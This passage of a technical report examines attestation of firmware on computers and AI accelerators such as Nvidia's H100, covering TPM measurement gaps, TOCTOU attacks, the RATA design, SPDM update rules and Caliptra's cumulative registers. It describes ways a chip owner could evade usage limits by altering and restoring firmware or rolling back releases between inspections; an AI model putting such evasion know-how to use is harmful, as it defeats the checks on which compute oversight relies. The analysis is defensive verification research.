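Such gaps can be very large. In *Problems with the Static Root of Trust for Measurement*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined the start-up firmware of a Dell Latitude E6400, a laptop released in 2008. The measuring code hashed 2,704 of the firmware's 1,703,936 bytes, or about 0.16%. Nearly all of the hashed bytes came from 42 compressed modules, the longest of which was 169,347 bytes. The code hashed only the first 64 bytes of each module. Those bytes include the module's size, so the developers probably expected any change in a module to show up there. Three other TPM registers, intended for the laptop's settings and for the code and settings of add-on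 hardware, all held the same value, which came from hashing a single byte. An administrator could have recorded these values from a new laptop as references and seen matches for years.

Lacko and Švenda built TPMSpy to test measured boot on many systems, including those whose source code isn't public. It independently checks a machine's record of its own measurements, but it can't find every omission.

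### Registers and logs

A TPM has 24 registers, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, reserves PCRs 0 to 7 for the machine's firmware and 8 to 15 for the operating system. Software can only extend them, as described earlier, and the TPM signs their values on request. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which Linux components use which register. These are the registers that matter here:

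| PCR | What goes into it | Where the machine logs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | Main event log |
| 7 | Secure-boot settings | Main event log |
| 9 | Initial file system | Main event log |
| 10 | Files hashed by IMA, Linux's file-measuring feature | IMA's log |
| 11 | Unified kernel image, then start-up milestones | Main event log, then systemd's log |
| 12 | Kernel command line | Main event log |
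| 15 | Machine ID, disk encryption key, file-system identifiers | systemd's log |

The initial file system is a small set of files that Linux loads into memory before it opens the main disk. A unified kernel image bundles those files with the kernel and its settings.

### How the tracing works

Lacko and Švenda ran each operating system in a virtual machine with a software TPM. Every command to the TPM then crosses a connection between two ordinary programs, where a third program can record it. They chose this setup because a test that relied on the event log would depend on the machine under test, and tracing inside the Linux kernel would miss everything that happens before the kernel starts. A probe on the wires to a separate TPM chip would need physical access, and it can't easily reach a TPM built into the processor.

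The procedure is as follows:

1. QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, tries to start the software TPM. A helper program takes its place, starts the real software TPM and TPMSpy, and connects QEMU to TPMSpy.
2. The virtual machine boots. TPMSpy passes on every command and response, and saves a copy with the time.
3. A script logs in to the virtual machine and collects the event log and the versions of the boot loader, kernel and systemd.
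4. Other scripts compare the extend commands in the trace with the entries in the log, looking for any that are missing, added, reordered or altered.
5. The researchers compare the registers in use with those that systemd's manual pages list for that version.

The trace can also show changes in measurement order that the registers' final values don't reflect. If two measurements for different registers swap places, both registers still end with their usual values.

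The main experiment covered systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. Lacko and Švenda booted each version 1,000 times on NixOS, a version of Linux suited to rebuilding old software exactly. They also traced Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11. TPMSpy had no measurable effect on Fedora's start-up time, so it probably did not disturb the order of events. The traces agreed with the main event logs for firmware and boot loaders, but the later stages of start-up were less consistent.

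### Components that nothing measured

The clearest omission was on NixOS. Linux has measured its initial file system into PCR 9 since kernel version 5.17, but NixOS used version 5.15 until February 2023. On the older kernel, the expected measurement was absent from both the trace and the log, so the two agreed and only the documentation showed that it was missing.

Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image lacked the expected measurements of the kernel command line in PCR 12 and the file-system identifiers in PCR 15. Lacko and Švenda give no cause for either. The missing command-line measurement may be harmless, because PCR 11 would already cover the command line if Fedora used the one built into the image. According to UAPI Group, the start-up code of a unified image measures the image's contents into PCR 11, and measures a command line into PCR 12 when someone overrides the built-in one.

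Some measurements are missing because of how the machine boots. By default, systemd makes its later measurements only if the machine boots through systemd's own start-up code for unified images. If an administrator chooses another boot method, the same version of systemd omits them.

TPMSpy can reveal a missing measurement only if that measurement is documented, because an unmeasured component produces no TPM command to trace. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge this limit, which matters most for firmware because manufacturers rarely document what they measure. For PCRs 0 to 7, the researchers could only look for unexpected changes between runs. Windows 11 had a distinctive pattern in PCRs 11 to 14, but Microsoft's documentation was not detailed enough to show whether any measurements were missing. TPMSpy would not have exposed the Dell laptop's fault either. The laptop's firmware computed the hash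 itself and sent the TPM only the digest, so a trace would not show how few bytes were hashed.

Finding that kind of fault requires examining the measuring code. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that does this without running the firmware on a real machine. The program finds the instructions that send a measurement to the TPM, traces it back to the hash function, and checks that the function is standard and that nothing alters its result on the way to the TPM. It then maps all the code that the measuring stage can reach and checks that each piece lies inside the memory that the firmware hashes. In a test, it detected a function that the researchers had added outside that memory.

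BootKeeper found the TPM instructions in 12 of 15 builds of three firmware programs, and one of the other three would not compile. A full analysis took under two minutes. But BootKeeper needs a readable copy of the firmware image, and it can miss code if a jump's destination depends on data from outside that image. The researchers tested it on two open-source programs and one of their own, so its performance on a manufacturer's closed firmware is uncertain.

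A verifier can also ignore a component that the machine measures. SC Media's *HP ThinPro vulnerability allows physical attackers to bypass disk encryption* (2026) describes a policy that released a disk key after checking the firmware and boot loader but not the kernel or initial file system.

### Measurements missing from the log

When a machine measures a component without logging it in the expected place, the signed register includes a measurement that is missing from the log. Recomputing the register from the log then gives a value that doesn't match the signed one, so a healthy machine fails attestation.

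Lacko and Švenda found that the main event log lacked measurements for three registers. IMA's entries for PCR 10 were in a separate file, because IMA can make hundreds of measurements and the main log has limited space. The later measurements in PCR 11 and all those in PCR 15 were in systemd's own log, which was introduced in version 255. systemd had been making some of these measurements since version 252, but before version 255 it recorded them only in the system's general journal. A verifier that receives only the main log therefore can't account for the values of these registers.

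Settings complicate this further. The measurement of the disk encryption key was absent by default on Fedora 43. When the researchers enabled it, it appeared in PCR 15 but not in the main log. Enabling an extra security measurement could therefore make a machine fail attestation if nobody updated the verifier.

Documentation can omit a measurement that the log records. systemd's boot loader began measuring the kernel command line into PCR 8 in version 230 (2016), but the manual did not mention this until version 248 (2021). Until then, an administrator who built a list of expected measurements from the manual would have found an unexplained entry in every machine's log.

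Real hardware has similar problems. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (2023), by the developer mjg59, describes a machine whose log did not reproduce the value in PCR 7, the register that shows whether secure boot was on. Intel's Boot Guard, a processor feature, makes some measurements before the firmware starts, and the firmware has to add them to the log afterwards. mjg59 recorded the traffic between the processor and the TPM and found that the firmware had calculated one of these entries incorrectly. Replacing it with the value sent to the TPM made the log match the register. The error was in the log rather than the measurements, and nothing suggested tampering.

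### Measurements made too late

A component that is already running when the machine measures it may be able to influence the result. Lacko and Švenda report no case of this among the Linux components they traced. The exception is inherent to measured boot, where the root of trust starts first and so has to measure itself on many machines.

The Dell laptop had this weakness as well as its poor coverage. Butterworth and colleagues showed that altered measuring code could send the TPM the digest of the original firmware. Hashing all 1.7 million bytes would not have prevented this, because the altered code could still have sent the old digest.

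Boot Guard addresses the problem by having the processor measure the firmware before it runs. The processor sends its first measurement at a privilege level that firmware can't use, which gives PCR 0 a different starting value, so firmware that tried to imitate the measurement would produce the wrong final value. This moves the root of trust into the processor, but Chevalier and colleagues note that researchers have found flaws in Boot Guard too.

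TPMSpy would have difficulty detecting late measurement in general. It records when a command reached the TPM, but not when the measured component began to run or which component sent the command. Lacko and Švenda suggest examining the virtual machine's state at each measurement, which could provide both.

### What an accelerator test would need

TPMSpy requires the tester to control the connection between the machine and its TPM. An H100 has no equivalent connection, because the same chip hashes the firmware, stores the digests and signs the report. Gu and colleagues could not observe the handovers inside the chip during start-up. TPMSpy can run a PC's start-up in a software copy of the PC, but an outsider cannot do this for an H100 unless Nvidia provides a software copy of the chip.

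A full test would need a simulator or development board that records which ranges of memory the chip hashes and executes as it starts, and when. The tester could then check that every executed range was hashed first and that its digest reached the report. The simulator or board would also need to record when the chip reads its settings and fuses. The tester would need a description of each measurement index, like the table that Nvidia publishes for the ConnectX-9. A supervising body could ask Nvidia to run the test in front of its inspectors, who would still have to trust that the simulator or board behaved like the chips on sale.

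Source-code review is a more established option. Under the OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2024), independent reviewers read a device's permanent start-up code and firmware, including the code that handles attestation. They publish a signed summary that identifies the firmware by its hash, so a verifier could check whether a device runs a reviewed version. NCC Group, a security company, points out that these reviews have no pass or fail result. The manufacturer also selects the reviewer and negotiates the scope, and the detailed report usually stays confidential. A supervising body would need to ensure that the scope included measurement coverage, and would probably want to choose the reviewer itself.

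### What outsiders can test

Standard protocol tests don't show how much of its firmware a device measures. DMTF's *SPDM Responder Validator* (2022) checks whether a device responds to requests as the SPDM standard requires, so a chip that hashed only 0.16% of its firmware could pass.

Outsiders can sometimes find a gap in attestation evidence by listing what it contains. On Nvidia's B300, a program called Fabric Manager controls the switches between GPUs, and the host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can't yet tie this program, its settings or the switches' routing tables to the evidence. If a rule limited how many GPUs an owner could connect, those tables would be among the first things an inspector would want to see.

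An outsider can test firmware by installing two official releases and comparing the reports. If a component differs between the releases but the measurements don't, they don't cover the part that differs. A changed measurement is weaker evidence of coverage. On the Dell laptop, a genuine update would probably have changed the size of at least one module, and therefore some of the few bytes that the laptop hashed. The register would then have changed, and a tester could easily have concluded that it covered the whole firmware.

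Changing one byte at a time would be more revealing, but the H100 refuses firmware that Nvidia has not signed. Nvidia could sign test images for a single designated GPU, with changes at places the supervising body picked at random. If a fraction u of the firmware is unmeasured, the chance that n such tests all miss the gap is

(1 − u)^n

One test would almost certainly have exposed the problem with the Dell laptop. Finding a gap of 1% with 95% probability would take about 300 tests, and testing would probably miss a gap of a few bytes.

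Reproducing the digest avoids this problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, separates measurements that outsiders can reproduce from those they can't because the software is closed. The H100 may allow partial reproduction, since its GSP firmware files are on the host's disk. An outsider could hash each file with SHA-384 and look for the result among the reference values in the driver manifest. If one matched, that measurement would cover every byte of the file, and the outsider wouldn't need the source code to confirm it. If none did, the chip might be hashing only part of the file or just leaving out a header, and the outsider could not tell which without Nvidia's help.

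## Memory changed after measurement: the RATA design

A chip can hash every byte of its firmware at start-up and still be running different code an hour later. The time-of-check to time-of-use gap can last months, because firmware can stay in memory that long between restarts. RATA, a design for small embedded processors, uses hardware to record when the code was last written to. Other designs hash the code again at intervals, which is simpler but misses changes that are undone before the next hash.

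### Three ways to change measured code

Someone can replace the code between hashing and loading. The H100 prevents this for its GSP firmware by copying each image before checking it.

Code can also change after loading, while it is running. Copying it first doesn't help, because the change happens in the chip's own copy.

The hardest change to catch is one that someone undoes before the next measurement, because even a new hash of the whole memory will then give the expected value. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. If each sensor attests its software once a day, malware could falsify the readings in between and restore the original program before the check. Keeping the schedule secret may not help, because the malware could restore the program when it detects the measurement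 request arriving over the network. The owner of a supervised accelerator could do the same with firmware that undercounts usage.

The 2008 paper *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, by Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, is an early analysis of the problem for computers with a TPM. It points out that a TPM register reflects the code at the time of measurement, not when the TPM signs a report. To demonstrate this, Bratus and colleagues altered a running program after its measurement and later restored it, and the TPM's registers never changed. Besides signing false reports, a TPM that releases a key only when its registers have approved values would release it to a machine whose software had changed since start-up.

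Their remedy was to make the hardware notice writes to measured memory. A processor's memory management unit translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations. Bratus and colleagues proposed that it should interrupt the processor whenever something writes to measured code, so that the interrupt could update the TPM. The update could work in two ways. The machine could hash the code again after every write and extend the register with the result, or it could extend the register with a random number r at the first write:

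new = H(old || r)

After that, the register would not match the value from an untampered start-up until the machine restarted. They chose the random number because it lets monitoring stop after the first write, which reduces overhead. But the verifier can't tell what changed, and an authorised update to running code would have the same effect as tampering.

The prototype used Xen, software that runs virtual machines, in place of the modified hardware. It detected all three alterations tested. One of them left the measured memory untouched but changed the address translation so that the program ran code from somewhere else. A monitor that watched only the original code's memory would have missed it. The prototype did not cover direct memory access (DMA), by which devices write to memory without going through the processor. It also could not detect attacks that misuse unaltered code by giving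 it malicious input.

Researchers have since demonstrated the gap on devices that use DICE, a standard for deriving a device's keys from measurements of its firmware.

### A new signature on an old hash

A nonce does not close the gap, because it makes the signature new but leaves the stored start-up hash as it was. The small devices that RATA builds on put the verifier's random challenge into the hash calculation instead:

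h = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, which the device derives here from its own secret K and the challenge. The device can't compute h before the challenge arrives, so a correct h shows that the device read its memory after the challenge arrived, but not what the memory contained earlier.

SPDM has a one-bit flag, MEAS_FRESH_CAP, with which a device declares how recent its measurements are. In the table of responder capabilities in version 1.4, DMTF defines its two values:

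- 0 means that the device may return measurements that it computed during its last reset.
- 1 means that the device must be able to recompute all its measurements without a reset, and must always return fresh ones.

A device that declares 0 is allowed to return old measurements but might still recompute some of them. A value of 1 is more useful, but the definition does not specify whether the device hashes the code in running memory or the copy in storage. If it hashes the stored copy, even a fresh measurement does not reflect a change in memory.

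Nvidia (2025) lists three SPDM capabilities for its network devices: supplying certificates, answering a challenge and returning signed measurements. The list does not include MEAS_FRESH_CAP. If it is complete, the devices set that flag to 0, and a verifier should assume their measurements may date from the last reset.

Nvidia does not appear to have published the value for its GPUs. When the driver opens an SPDM connection, it compares the GPU's attributes with expected values and stops if they differ. Nvidia's *SPDM Object Module*, the open-source file that calls this check, does not list the expected values. A supervising body could find the value by recording a GPU's reply to the driver's capabilities request. Until then, it should assume that a GPU's report describes the GPU's state at the last reset.

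### How RATA records the last change

RATA stands for Remote Attestation with TOCTOU (time-of-check to time-of-use) Avoidance. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon designed it for processors such as the Texas Instruments MSP430, which have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, run at 1 to 16 MHz, and execute programs directly from program memory without address translation. RATA extends an earlier attestation system called VRASED. In VRASED, code in read-only memory computes the keyed hash, and a small circuit resets the processor if other software interferes.

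Ordinary attestation is meant to show that the memory was correct when the device hashed it. RATA is meant to show that the memory was correct throughout a period chosen by the verifier. Let AR(t) be the contents of the attested memory at time t, and let M be the expected contents. The security definition takes the form of a game:

1. The verifier chooses a starting time t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can request measurements at will.
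3. At a later time t_att, the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The attacker wins by returning an answer that the verifier accepts as proof of M, even though AR(t) ≠ M at some time t between t₀ and t_att.

A design is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ negl(l)

where l is the length of the secret key and negl(l) is a function that shrinks faster than 1/l, 1/l², 1/l³ and so on. A verifier that wants to know about the past two hours sets t₀ to two hours before the challenge. Against ordinary attestation, an attacker can win every time by altering the program and restoring it before the measurement.

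One version of RATA needs a reliable clock that software cannot change. A circuit monitors the signals that the processor and the DMA controller produce when they write to memory. When either writes to the attested region, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved location called LMT, for "latest modification time". If software tries to write to LMT, the circuit resets the processor.

LMT lies inside the attested region, so the keyed hash covers it. The device sends LMT along with the hash h, and the verifier accepts the answer only if

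LMT < t₀ and h = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), M)

where M includes the LMT value that the device sent. Suppose the manufacturer installs a program on Monday at 09:00 and the verifier sets t₀ to 10:00. On Tuesday someone alters the program at 14:00 and restores it at 14:10. On Wednesday the program is correct, but LMT contains Tuesday 14:10, so an honest answer fails the first test. If the device claims that LMT is still Monday 09:00, the first test passes, but the hash no longer matches because it covers the true value.

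Many cheap processors have no secure clock, so the other version stores a challenge in LMT instead of a time. If anything has written to the attested region since the last check, the circuit copies the next valid challenge into LMT before the device computes the hash. Otherwise LMT doesn't change.

Suppose the verifier sends challenge c₁ after a new program is installed. The device stores c₁ in LMT, and the verifier records the value and the time. At the next check, the verifier sends c₂. If LMT still contains c₁, nothing has written to the program since the first check. If someone then alters and restores the program, the device will store the next challenge, c₃, in LMT. LMT then shows that the program changed after the last successful check, but not exactly when.

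This version works only if the device can tell that a challenge came from the verifier. Otherwise an attacker could alter the program and then send c₁ again, which would put the old value back in LMT. VRASED already authenticates requests, and it rejects any challenge that is not larger than the previous one, so the attacker can't reuse c₁.

Both versions treat a restart as a change, because reprogramming the chip through a cable requires restarting it. A power cut therefore looks the same as a possible alteration, and the verifier needs other records to tell them apart. LMT holds only the latest change. If someone alters the program at 11:00 and an authorised update follows at noon, LMT will show only the update. So a verifier should check each device immediately before updating it.

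### What RATA costs and what it leaves out

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built both versions on a programmable chip, using an open-source copy of the MSP430. The table gives the number of lookup tables and registers, the basic units of logic and storage on such a chip.

| Design | Lookup tables | Registers | Increase over the plain processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain processor | 1,849 | 692 | |
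| VRASED | 1,862 | 698 | 0.7% and 0.9% |
| RATA with a clock | 1,875 | 702 | 1.4% and 1.4% |
| RATA without a clock | 1,919 | 725 | 3.8% and 4.8% |

RATA adds no running time to a measurement and can make it much shorter. If LMT shows that a program has not changed since its last full check, the device can hash just the 32 bytes of LMT. Hashing 4 kilobytes of program memory takes VRASED 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second at 8 MHz. Hashing only LMT took about a tenth as long.

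The evidence that RATA works as intended is unusually strong. An automated checker confirmed in under a second that the circuit follows the rules for LMT. A separate proof shows that anyone who could win the game against RATA could also forge VRASED's reports. Both results depend on the assumptions about the hardware, and neither covers an attacker who physically tampers with the circuit.

RATA also leaves data memory out of the attested region, because code on these processors can run only from program memory, so malware has to be written there first. An attacker who corrupts data to make the original code misbehave would leave LMT unchanged. RATA can support methods that check which path a program took, but it does not replace them.

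The record can show that a whole group of devices was unaltered at the same time. This matters if malware can move from one device to another ahead of the checks. For n devices, the guaranteed period runs from the latest of their last changes to the earliest of the verifier's requests:

(max[t(LMT₁), …, t(LMTₙ)], min[t(Req₁), …, t(Reqₙ)])

If three devices last changed at 08:00, 09:00 and 09:30, and the verifier sent its requests at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10, all three were in their approved state from 09:30 to 12:00. If one device had last changed after the first request, there would be no such period.

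### Measuring again at intervals

Repeated hashing does not need a circuit that watches every write. Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, use it to protect the secure side of Arm's TrustZone, a technology that separates sensitive software from the main operating system on many phones and embedded devices. PDRIMA hashes the secure kernel and its applications when they load. It hashes them again when

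current time − time of last measurement > chosen interval

The repeat measurement covers only the parts that should never change, such as code. If the new hash differs from the original, PDRIMA blocks the operation in progress or raises an alert. It also adds each repeat measurement to a log in which every entry contains the previous entry's hash.

On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small hobbyist computer, PDRIMA increased the secure system's start-up time from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Loading an application took about 22–28% longer with measurement alone and 35–40% longer when PDRIMA also compared the result with a reference value. Mao and Chang give no figures for the repeated measurements, though those figures would be the most useful for judging how often a device could run them.

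PDRIMA's threat model also excludes TOCTOU attacks. Repeated hashing can still detect a lasting change, but an attacker who makes and undoes a change between two measurements leaves both hashes correct. PDRIMA's measuring code also runs inside the kernel it measures, so an attacker who took over the kernel could presumably alter that code too. Copilot, an older system that Bratus and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by using a separate plug-in card to hash the operating system's memory.

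How often a verifier must check depends on how long an alteration lasts. Suppose that altered code stays in memory for d minutes, and that a trustworthy mechanism hashes the running code at random times, on average once every T minutes. The chance that at least one check falls during the alteration is

1 − e^(−d/T)

The chance is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%, for a ten-minute alteration and an average of one check an hour. With one check a day at a random time, it is 10/1,440, or about 0.7%. The table applies the formula to other durations.

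| How long the altered code stays in memory | One random check a day on average | One random check an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 15% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 99.97% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

An owner who wanted to evade a limit during a month-long training run would probably need altered firmware for most of the month, so even daily checks would almost certainly find it. Hourly checks would almost certainly miss a change that lasted less than a second, which might be long enough to reset a usage counter or copy a secret key. To catch a ten-minute change with 95% probability, checks would have to run every 3.3 minutes on average.

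Repeating an alteration makes it easier to catch. If the owner ran altered code for ten minutes on each of 30 days, hourly random checks would have about a 99% chance of finding it at least once, and daily checks about a 19% chance. But the timing has to be unpredictable, because an owner who knew that checks came exactly on the hour could run altered code between them indefinitely.

These figures also hold only if altered code can't detect a check in advance. If it can detect the request and restore the original code before hashing begins, more frequent checks won't help. The device should therefore schedule the checks itself, using a mechanism that the altered code can't observe.

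To catch every possible alteration this way, the device would have to leave less time between checks than the fastest attack needs. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate what this would cost on an MSP430. If an attack takes a million cycles and each measurement takes 3.6 million, the share of time left for useful work is at most

1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

The device would spend the other 78% hashing itself, and a faster attack would leave even less.

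All of this applies only when the device reads its memory again. Frequent reports of a start-up hash can reveal that a device has restarted with different firmware, but no number of them can reveal changes made since the restart.

### What would carry over to a GPU

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, more than a million times as much as an MSP430 can address. Most of it holds models and data that change constantly. Gu and colleagues counted 3,941 writes to the GPU's protected memory during the lifetime of one virtual machine, through one route that does not carry most of the data. If RATA watched all 80 gigabytes, LMT would always be only moments old, and the verifier would learn nothing from it.

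The firmware's code is a much better target because it should rarely change after loading. If it occupied 50 megabytes, for example, it would take up less than a tenth of one percent of the GPU's memory. A circuit could record writes to that region only, and hashing it repeatedly would also be practical. If hashing ran at one gigabyte per second, the firmware would take a twentieth of a second, compared with 80 seconds for the whole memory.

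Slow hashing is a security problem as well as a performance problem. If other code can run during hashing, malware could move from memory that the chip has not yet hashed to memory that it has. VRASED prevents this by letting nothing interrupt the measurement, but an accelerator would have to stop its work until the hashing finished. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon describe an alternative called SMARM, which hashes blocks of memory in a random order and allows interruptions between them. Malware might still escape detection by luck, but repeating the procedure makes that less likely.

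Watching the writes would be harder on a GPU than on a microcontroller. Only the processor and the DMA controller can write to memory on an MSP430, while on an H100 the GSP, SEC2, the copy engines and the units that run customers' programs all handle data in the GPU's memory. The circuit would have to sit where all these writes come together, or watch each source separately. GPUs also translate addresses, so the circuit would need to protect the translation tables too, for the reason Bratus and colleagues found. Firmware that runs from small memories inside the security processors would need its own monitoring.

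The firewall in confidential mode blocks one important route to the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues write that with the mode off, the host's administrators can both read and modify that memory. Some regions may have separate protection, but a supervising body would need to know whether the firmware's region is one of them and whether the owner had switched the mode off between inspections.

Leaving out data would be more serious on a supervised GPU than on a sensor. If the firmware reads a usage limit from a setting in memory, someone could raise the limit without changing any code. As a partial solution, Bratus and colleagues suggest letting programmers put values that should stay fixed after start-up into a region that the hardware then seals. That region could hold a usage limit, but a usage counter has to change as the chip works, so the firmware would need to protect it in some other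 way.

SAGE, a research system that Gu and colleagues mention, may be an alternative to new hardware. It uses a protected program on the main processor to establish trust in a GPU after startup, without changes to the GPU. To use SAGE for supervision, though, the body would have to trust a program running on the owner's server.

Preventing changes may suit a GPU better than recording them. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon decided against locking program memory because microcontrollers are often hard to reach and need remote updates. An H100 loads its GSP firmware from the host each time it starts, so the hardware could lock the code until the next reset and still accept a new version at the next start. The main drawback would be that the firmware could no longer be updated without a restart. Nvidia may already lock some of this memory, but a supervising body could rely on the lock only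 if the signed report showed that it was on and the owner could not release it without a reset.

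## Firmware replaced while the chip runs: SPDM's update rules and Caliptra's cumulative record

Locking firmware in memory until the next reset would also block legitimate updates that data centres want to install without a restart. The accelerators in a large training job wait for one another's results, so restarting one can interrupt them all. If a job on 6,000 accelerators stops for ten minutes, the owner loses 1,000 accelerator-hours. Delaying the restart leaves known security flaws unpatched. Some chips therefore accept *hitless* updates, which replace running firmware without rebooting the chip or the server.

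A hitless update can make a boot-time measurement out of date without any tampering. If a chip switches from version A to version B but still reports its boot-time digest, the verifier matches that digest to firmware that is no longer running. If the chip reports only B's digest, the verifier can't tell that A ran first.

The missing history could matter to a supervising body because an owner might install a genuine old firmware release with a faulty usage counter for a training run, then return to the approved release before the inspection. Secure boot would not stop this unless the device also rejected old versions.

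### What SPDM requires after an update

A verifier opens an SPDM connection by sending a GET_VERSION request. Under version 1.4 of DMTF's standard, if a run-time change to measured code or configuration takes effect after the device has answered, the device must either silently discard every request made outside a session or answer it with the error RequestResynch. It must do so until the verifier sends GET_VERSION again, which cancels everything the two sides had agreed, including any open sessions, and restarts the negotiation.

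The rule prevents a verifier from unknowingly combining evidence from before and after an update. It also prompts the verifier to fetch the device's certificates again, which is necessary if the device derives its signing key from its firmware.

A discarded request looks the same to the verifier as a network fault. A supervising body should therefore try GET_VERSION before recording a silent device as offline. If the device answers GET_VERSION after ignoring earlier requests, its firmware may have been updated.

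Different rules apply inside a session, which is a protected channel with its own keys. When the verifier opens the session, it sets a bit called TerminationPolicy:

- With 0, the device must end the session once an update that affects its measurements has taken effect.
- With 1, the device follows its own policy. DMTF's example is a device that ends the session whenever an update changes the security version of the firmware that manages SPDM sessions.

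The device ends the session by returning the error RequestSessionTerminated or by ignoring requests in the session until it receives GET_VERSION. DMTF's list of error codes mentions this error only for a policy of 1, but the policy's definition allows it for both settings, so a verifier should handle it under either one.

A supervising body would want the value 0, because an open session would then be evidence that no measured update had taken effect since the session began. A power cut should end the session too, because the device would presumably lose the session keys. But the body would have to maintain a connection to every device, and each network failure would look like a possible update.

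A body that connects only for inspections learns much less. It starts each inspection with GET_VERSION, so it never sees the error that an earlier update would have caused. Requests outside a session also lack the session's protection, so an owner whose server relays them might be able to restart the connection without the remote verifier noticing.

SPDM also allows for updates that happen during an inspection. A verifier can request measurements one at a time and ask for a signature only on the last response, which then covers them all. If an earlier measurement changes in the meantime, the signed list is out of date. A two-bit field in the signed response deals with this:

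- 01 means that the device detected a change in the earlier measurements.
- 10 means that it detected no change.
- 00 means that it does not detect such changes.

A verifier should therefore be reassured only by the value 10. It can also set a flag to request the measurements that a pending update will produce. If these differ from the current measurements, an update is waiting, and the verifier can check the new firmware against the manufacturer's manifest before it runs.

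These rules depend on the device's own firmware to follow them. They apply to updates that the device carries out, so an unauthorised change to its memory would not trigger them. The H100's attestation report uses SPDM 1.1, so a supervising body should not assume that an H100 supports everything in version 1.4.

### How Caliptra measures firmware

SPDM's rules show that something changed but do not preserve a history. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, keeps a history of the changes. Microsoft announced it jointly with AMD, Google and Nvidia, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware project, now hosts its development. Chip designers can build it into processors, accelerators, network adapters and storage devices.

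According to the 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre of a larger chip. It has its own processor, read-only memory and key storage, and starts and creates its keys in less than 200 milliseconds. Writing for Microsoft in *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) described the newer version as a complete security subsystem, whereas version 1.0 provided only identity and measurement.

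Chip designers can integrate Caliptra in two modes. In passive mode, the surrounding chip's start-up code hashes each piece of firmware except Caliptra's own and stores the digest in Caliptra before running the firmware. Caliptra's read-only code checks and measures Caliptra's own firmware. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authenticates the firmware for the rest of the chip.

The mode affects how much a verifier has to trust the surrounding chip. In passive mode, if the chip's start-up code hashed only part of a component, as on the Dell laptop, Caliptra would still sign the incomplete measurement. Caliptra's read-only code can hold eight deposited measurements before its main firmware loads. If the chip exceeds that number, attestation must be disabled until the next cold reset, which prevents a report from being issued with entries missing.

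### Keys derived layer by layer

Caliptra derives its keys with a method called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. Each stage of start-up combines its own secret with a hash of the next stage's code and passes on only the result:

1. At a cold boot, the hardware recovers a unique secret from the chip's fuses, uses it to derive the device's permanent identity key, and erases the secret.
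2. Caliptra's read-only code derives a second identity key that also depends on random data in the fuses. The owner can add to this data.
3. The read-only code hashes the first replaceable code, mixes the hash and the device's security state into the previous secret, and derives a new key from the result.
4. The first replaceable code does the same with a hash of the main firmware, which CHIPS Alliance calls runtime firmware.

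If S₀ is the secret behind the second identity key, the last two steps are, in outline:

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(first replaceable code) || security state)

S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(runtime firmware))

Each layer's key signs a certificate for the next layer's key. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes the same general pattern, in which each layer derives the next layer's secret from its own rather than from the original device secret.

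The H100 also derives its attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, but Caliptra's published layers show which keys a change affects. New runtime firmware changes S₂ but not S₁. Unlocking the debug functions changes the security state, which changes S₁ and everything derived from it. Runtime firmware never receives S₁, so a flawed version B can't calculate version A's key.

These keys depend on the firmware running now, not on what ran before it. If a device goes from firmware A to B and back to A, it derives the same S₂ and runtime key as at the start, so Caliptra needs a separate record to show that B ever ran.

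### A current and a cumulative measurement

Caliptra keeps that record in 32 registers of 384 bits each, which work like a TPM's. The important ones come mostly in pairs:

| Register | What it describes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First replaceable code and start-up settings | Current |
| 1 | First replaceable code and start-up settings | Cumulative |
| 2 | Runtime firmware and the manifest packaged with it | Current |
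| 3 | Runtime firmware and the manifest packaged with it | Cumulative |
| 31 | Measurements that the rest of the chip deposits | Cumulative |

Caliptra records firmware measurements in pairs of registers, one current and one cumulative, and updates both at every cold boot and every hitless update. The current register describes only the firmware in use, while the cumulative register extends its old value with the new measurement. CHIPS Alliance keeps this arrangement in revision 2.1 of the specification.

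A hitless update can replace the runtime firmware but not the first replaceable code. Caliptra does not start if that code's digest or the owner's key has changed since the cold boot. A verifier looking for past versions of Caliptra's firmware should therefore start with registers 2 and 3.

Let a and b be the measurements of runtime versions A and B. (Caliptra measures the firmware and its packaged manifest, but one letter for each version keeps the formulas short.) The device starts with A, switches to B, and returns to A. The current register then holds:

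- after starting with A: H(0 || a)
- after switching to B: H(0 || b)
- after returning to A: H(0 || a)

The cumulative register holds:

- after starting with A: c₁ = H(0 || a)
- after switching to B: c₂ = H(c₁ || b)
- after returning to A: c₃ = H(c₂ || a)

Written out in full, the last value is

c₃ = H(H(H(0 || a) || b) || a)

A verifier that checked only the current register would see the approved value and pass the device. The cumulative register still holds a different value, and the owner can't return it to c₁ without a cold boot, because software can only extend it. Reinstalling A without ever running B would also change the cumulative register, to H(c₁ || a). A verifier can therefore tell from a difference between the two registers that an update took place, but not which version it installed.

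### Reading the history

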